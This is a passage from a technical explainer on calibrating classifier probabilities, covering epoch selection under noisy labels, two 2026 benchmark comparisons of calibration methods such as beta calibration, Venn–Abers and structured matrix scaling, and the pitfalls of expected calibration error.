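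Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators, who made different numbers of mistakes. The validation and test labels contained the same kinds of mistakes. The table compares two ways of choosing the last epoch when the final system uses temperature scaling and both kinds of averaging.

| Wrong labels | Epoch chosen by each network's raw loss | Epoch chosen by the final system's loss | Final test log loss, first choice | Final test log loss, second choice |
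|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 100 | 0.234 | 0.233 |
| 9% | 10 | 53 | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| 17% | 8 | 31 | 0.916 | 0.859 |
| 40% | 8 | 25 | 1.437 | 1.399 |

With 17% wrong labels, the single networks had a higher log loss at epoch 31 (1.189) than at epoch 8 (1.009), but the system built from the later networks was still better than the one built from the earlier networks. Ranjan and colleagues explain that a network keeps learning useful patterns from correct labels while it memorises the wrong ones. Its predictions for mislabelled images change often from epoch to epoch, so averaging cancels much of the memorisation. The best temperature also rose during training on the noisiest labels, which indicates growing overconfidence.

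The gains were also large on satellite photographs in 62 land-use classes, where the label is often hard to determine from the image. Choosing by the final system's loss lowered the test log loss from 1.494 to 1.305, and choosing by its error lowered the test error from 38.0% to 34.9%. On five prediction tasks with census data, the log loss fell by at most 0.005. Fine-tuning the language model LLaMA-2-7B on chat conversations improved its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by more than 1.5 times as much with the new selection method as with the old.

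These results support choosing a model by the performance of the whole system that will use it, but they don't isolate the effect of calibration. Temperature scaling can't change a network's predicted classes, so the lower test error on the satellite photographs must come from averaging and the choice of epochs. Averaging can also lower refinement error, because it combines information from several networks, which no function of a single network's predictions can do. The image experiments by Berta and colleagues are a cleaner test of recalibration, and their gains of 4% or less are a better guide for an analyst who plans to use one network and one temperature.

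## Two large comparisons of calibration methods from 2026

Many of the experiments described so far tested a few calibration methods on a few dozen problems at most, and often the people running them had invented one of the methods. Two studies from 2026 are much broader. In January, Manokhin and Grønhaug published *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, which recommends beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction as starting points for tabular problems with two classes. *CalArena*, published in May, covers 1,791 pairs of a data set and a trained classifier. Beta calibration did well there too, but on the two-class tabular data Venn–Abers was barely better than no calibration. Both studies use the 30 two-class problems in TabArena, a public suite of tabular data sets, so the choice of data can't fully explain the different results for Venn–Abers.

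### Twenty-one classifiers with default settings

Manokhin and Grønhaug used 21 classifiers with their default settings, from naive Bayes and logistic regression to CatBoost's boosted trees and TabICL, a pretrained network that reads the labelled cases as part of its input. They divided each data set into five folds, trained on four and tested on the fifth. For the calibrated versions, they held out part of the four training folds as the calibration set. Each calibration method has up to 3,150 comparisons between a calibrated and an uncalibrated classifier.

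| Method | Average relative change in log loss | Share of comparisons in which log loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% |

Beta calibration helped more often than Venn–Abers, but Venn–Abers had the better average because it had fewer severe failures and slightly more very large gains. Isotonic regression lowered the average Brier loss by 3.74% but slightly raised the average log loss. Its probabilities of 0 and 1 would produce this pattern. The fifth method, Pearsonify, which builds intervals around the probabilities, raised the log loss considerably.

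These averages depend on some very large improvements. Venn–Abers failed to lower the log loss in 36.8% of comparisons. Even if it never raised the loss, its average reduction in the other comparisons must have been at least 14.17%/0.632, or about 22%. Reductions that large require scores that are badly wrong before calibration. Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a simple neural network tended to have a higher log loss than a model that gave every case the overall rate. The data preparation probably made some of them worse, since it coded categories as arbitrary integers and replaced missing numbers with 0 for every classifier.

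The best classifiers gained much less from calibration. TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine, which adds up small effects of individual features, ranked ahead of their calibrated versions on log loss. TabPFN, a pretrained network like TabICL, ranked slightly better with beta calibration than without.

### What the calibration set costs

Manokhin and Grønhaug warn that when they calibrate a classifier, it trains on fewer cases and a map alters its scores. Their comparison measures the combined effect. Suppose a strong classifier has a log loss of 0.300 when it trains on all the available cases and 0.306 when some of them go into a calibration set. If a map then lowers the loss by 0.003, to 0.303, the calibrated version still does worse than the original, even though the map improved the probabilities. For a weak classifier whose map lowers the loss by 0.2, the same increase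 of 0.006 from training on fewer cases hardly matters.

Their ranking results show that the smaller training set had some effect. Every calibration method worsened the ranking of cases more often than it improved it. Platt scaling and beta calibration normally apply rising curves, which preserve the ranking, so the change with these two methods must come almost entirely from the retrained classifier. It averaged well under 1%, and for beta calibration the average was slightly positive (0.062%).

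The study doesn't include a third version of each classifier, trained on the smaller set but left uncalibrated, which would separate the two effects. That version's loss minus the original's would be the effect of withholding the cases, and the rest of the difference would be the effect of the map. Without that version, the study can't show whether calibration maps harm strong classifiers or whether those classifiers are harmed more by losing training data. It also includes no significance tests.

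Withholding data also affects computing time. CatBoost often trained faster because it had fewer cases to learn from. TabICL does most of its computation when it makes predictions, so scoring the calibration set made it take far longer to prepare.

### Why expected calibration error misranks methods

One of the 21 classifiers in the January study ignored the features and predicted the overall rate of positives for every case. It had the best average rank (3.16) on the estimated calibration index, a measure related to expected calibration error. Like model C in the first section's hundred-case example, it was nearly calibrated but did not distinguish between cases.

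This makes the measure dangerous for choosing a calibration map, because a map can lower it by discarding information. Model B from the same example gave forecasts of 0.95 and 0.05 to groups with true rates of 0.80 and 0.20. Two maps correct it equally well by expected calibration error:

| Forecasts for the two groups | Expected calibration error | Brier loss | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
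| 0.95 and 0.05, uncalibrated | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.25 |

Binning can also hide errors. If half the cases in a bin score 0.82 and have a true rate of 0.88, while the other half score 0.88 and have a true rate of 0.82, the errors cancel and the bin looks perfect. Chance, by contrast, adds apparent error. In a bin of 100 cases with a true rate of one half, even perfectly calibrated forecasts differ from the observed rate by 0.04 on average. The result therefore depends on the number of bins and cases, and studies that use different bins can rank the same methods differently.

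The *CalArena* team instead measure post-hoc improvement, which is the test loss of the original scores minus the test loss after calibration. A proper loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so

improvement = fall in calibration error − rise in refinement error.

As the previous section explained, no map applied to a fixed classifier's predictions can lower their refinement error. The last term is therefore zero or more, and the calibration error must fall by at least as much as the loss does. In the table, the first map lowers the Brier loss by 0.0225, entirely by reducing calibration error. The constant forecast removes the same calibration error but adds 0.09 of refinement error, so the loss rises by 0.0675.

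The argument is about expected losses, so a useless map can still appear to help by chance on a small test set. The argument also requires the classifier to stay the same. In the January study, the calibrated classifier was trained on different data, so its refinement error can rise or fall.

Some methods in the benchmark ranked very differently on expected calibration error and Brier loss. Across 832 pairings of an older tabular classifier with a two-class data set, histogram binning with equal numbers of cases per bin gave the largest reduction in expected calibration error, 0.024. It also had the worst average change in Brier loss of the 20 entrants, an increase of 0.0044. Quadratic scaling had the best average change in Brier loss but ranked 13th on expected calibration error.

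On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same kind of binning lowered the expected calibration error by 2.8 percentage points but also lowered accuracy by 74 points. With ten bins per class, the top bin for a class holds a tenth of all images. Only about one image in 1,000 belongs to the class, so at most about 1% of the images in that bin do. On average, an image falls into the top bin for 100 classes, all of which get a probability of around 1%. The expected calibration error is then low because the classifier's confidence and accuracy are both close to zero.

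### The rankings in CalArena

*CalArena* uses stored predictions from earlier projects. For each pair, it provides the probabilities and labels of the calibration and test cases, so researchers can test a new calibration method without retraining a classifier. One part of the benchmark, from a collection called TabRepo, covers eight older learners, including logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Another part covers 11 strong recent models on TabArena data, and the rest covers image classifiers.

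The team ranked the methods by win rate, which for each pair is the share of the other methods that a method beat on Brier loss. The uncalibrated scores were ranked as if they were another method. A win rate of 0.5 for them therefore means that they beat half of the calibration methods on average, though a particular method may help more or less than half of the time.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Win rate of uncalibrated scores | Leading methods and their win rates |
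|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 832 | about 0.5 | spline calibration, quadratic scaling, beta calibration; at most about 0.6 |
| TabArena, two classes | 314 | below 0.5 | the same three; above 0.7 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | below 0.2 | Platt scaling on log-odds; above 0.8 |
| TabRepo, more classes | 520 | below 0.5 | structured matrix scaling; above 0.7 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | below 0.2 | structured matrix scaling; almost 0.95 |

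Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration had the best average results on the two-class benchmarks. All three fit logistic curves with two or three parameters. Spline calibration, which fits a flexible curve with a penalty on bends, came fourth. On benchmarks with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling performed best, followed by the structured and plain versions of vector scaling.

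The average changes in Brier loss show how small most of these differences are:

| Method | TabRepo, two classes | TabArena, two classes | Images, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | −0.0036 | −0.0025 | −0.0321 |
| Beta calibration | −0.0034 | −0.0025 | −0.0317 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | −0.0030 | −0.0025 | −0.0339 |
| Platt scaling on raw probabilities | −0.0016 | −0.0005 | −0.0108 |
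| Venn–Abers | −0.0028 | −0.0016 | −0.0348 |
| Centred isotonic regression | −0.0030 | −0.0021 | −0.0260 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.0023 | −0.0015 | −0.0302 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | +0.0044 | +0.0030 | −0.0260 |

Calibration matters about ten times as much for the image classifiers as for the tabular ones. Calibrating a tuned tabular classifier helps little on average, and a poor choice of map can hurt more than a good one would help. However, the image results come from only 13 pairs and three data sets.

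Platt scaling did much better on log-odds than on raw probabilities, as expected from the algebra in the section on sigmoids. This difference may also explain why it did poorly in the January study, where the published formula applies the sigmoid to the classifier's score without first converting it to log-odds.

The team that built the benchmark also invented two of its winners, quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling. They probably first tested structured matrix scaling on the same 65 multiclass data sets from TabRepo, so the benchmark's result for that method is partly a repeat. However, the data and code are public, and beta calibration, which other researchers invented, came within 0.0004 of quadratic scaling in every column of the table.

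### Smooth curves, staircases and small trees

Centred isotonic regression assigns each group's rate only to the group's average score and connects these points with straight lines. In the eight-case example from the section on ten learning methods, ordinary isotonic regression gave scores of 0.48 and 0.60 the same probability, 0.67. The centred version gives them about 0.58 and 0.67, so it keeps their order and more of the information in the scores.

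This small change improved the average Brier loss on both tabular benchmarks in the table, but not on the images. *CalArena* takes the tabular difference as evidence that smooth maps are better. But the centred version is still flat at both ends, where it can output exact zeros and ones. On the two-class TabRepo data, both versions raised the average log loss by about 0.16, while Venn–Abers, which also relies on isotonic regression, lowered it by 0.016.

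With more than two classes, many of the methods calibrate one class at a time and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Spline calibration, used this way, beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on data sets with three classes, but fell behind as the team added data sets with four, five and six classes. Ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform forecast, performed best on ImageNet. The team did not run structured matrix scaling there because it would have been too slow.

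Fitting a calibration map means predicting a label from a score, so the team also tried general-purpose boosted trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost mostly did worse than the dedicated methods, even though only they could use cross-validation to decide when to stop training. In a separate test on the two-class TabRepo data, the team started from a CatBoost model with 100 trees and default settings. Limiting the trees to a depth of three improved it, as did requiring the probability never to fall as the score rises, and combining the two changes worked best. These restrictions make the trees less able to fit noise, as a penalty does for matrix scaling.

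The choice between raw logits and log probabilities as input can matter too. Adding the same constant to all of a network's logits doesn't change its probabilities, but vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by a separate number, so the constant can shift each class by a different amount. Log probabilities are unaffected by the constant. On ImageNet, vector scaling never improved on the uncalibrated network when applied to raw logits, but roughly matched its Brier loss when applied to log probabilities. On the smaller image problems, the choice made no clear difference.

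### Why the two studies disagree about Venn–Abers

The two comparisons differ most obviously in how they summarise results. An average of relative changes gives great weight to extreme cases, while a win rate ignores the size of each win. If a method raises the loss by 2% for nine classifiers and lowers it by 90% for a tenth, its average change is −7.2%, even though it helped only one of the ten.

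*CalArena* also reports average changes in loss, so a reader can check this explanation with the classifiers held fixed:

| Two-class benchmark | Change in log loss, Venn–Abers | Change in log loss, beta calibration | Rank of Venn–Abers on log loss | Rank of Venn–Abers on Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | −0.0162 | −0.0122 | 4th | 9th |
| TabArena | −0.0128 | −0.0143 | 7th | 9th |
| Images | −1.1515 | −1.1155 | 1st | 1st |

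On the TabRepo data, Venn–Abers beats beta calibration on average log loss, as in the January study, but by win rate it does little better than the uncalibrated scores. On the images, it comes first on both averages but only fourth by win rate. The choice between averages and win rates alone can therefore change the ranking. The differences are uncertain, since the 95% interval around the first figure extends 0.0235 on either side, though much of that width comes from variation between data sets that affects both methods.

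Averaging the results on the TabArena data, which both studies use, does not put Venn–Abers ahead. A likely reason for its different rankings is the choice of classifiers. The January study included many weak ones with default settings, while the later study used 11 strong models with tuned settings. Venn–Abers never returns an exact 0 or 1, which helps most when the scores contain confident mistakes. Manokhin and Grønhaug show that the effect of calibration varies greatly between classifiers, with linear discriminant analysis generally improving and CatBoost getting worse. Neither study tests whether the mix of classifiers explains the different rankings.

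The smaller training set in the January study probably explains little of this disagreement. All five methods needed a calibration set there, so the loss of training data affected them about equally. It better explains why strong models seldom gained from any method. With the classifiers fixed, the leading maps lowered the average log loss of the 11 strong TabArena models by about 0.014. TabICL is one of the 11, but these averages do not show its own result. The improvement suggests that strong models still have some calibration error worth removing when calibration does not reduce their training data.

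The later study has a different problem in that it fitted the calibration maps to the same cases it had used to choose each classifier's settings. A flexible map such as isotonic regression can fit more of the chance effects of that choice than a two-parameter curve can. This may have worsened the results for Venn–Abers, which uses isotonic regression. The study did not repeat the comparison with a fresh calibration set, so the effect of this reuse on the ranking is unknown.

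The criterion for choosing the settings may matter more. For the TabRepo classifiers it was the raw log loss, which favours settings that are already well calibrated and so leaves less for a calibration map to correct. For the two-class TabArena models it was the area under the ROC curve, which measures only ranking, not calibration. That may be why the benefit of calibration was clearer on TabArena. The multiclass TabArena results are consistent with this explanation, since the criterion was log loss and the best average improvement in Brier loss was only 0.0003. But the data sets also differ, and no experiment in the paper changes only the criterion.

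### Calibration methods with fixed settings

Many calibration methods have hyperparameters of their own, which *CalArena* kept fixed. Histogram binning always started with ten bins, although Gupta and Ramdas recommend more bins for larger calibration sets. The penalty strengths in Dirichlet calibration and structured matrix scaling also stayed the same. *CalArena* explains that tuning would mean fitting each method many times per pair, which was too slow for some of the programs.

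Fixed settings favour methods that have good defaults or nothing to tune. On the multiclass image problems, structured matrix scaling lowered the Brier loss by 0.052 on average, while Dirichlet calibration lowered it by less than 0.001. Yet in the earlier image experiments, Kull and colleagues' matrix, with penalties tuned for each network, roughly matched structured matrix scaling. Much of the gap in the benchmark may therefore come from Dirichlet calibration's default penalty. Tuning that penalty on the calibration set might close the gap, but if the set is small, it might also select a penalty that fits noise in the data.
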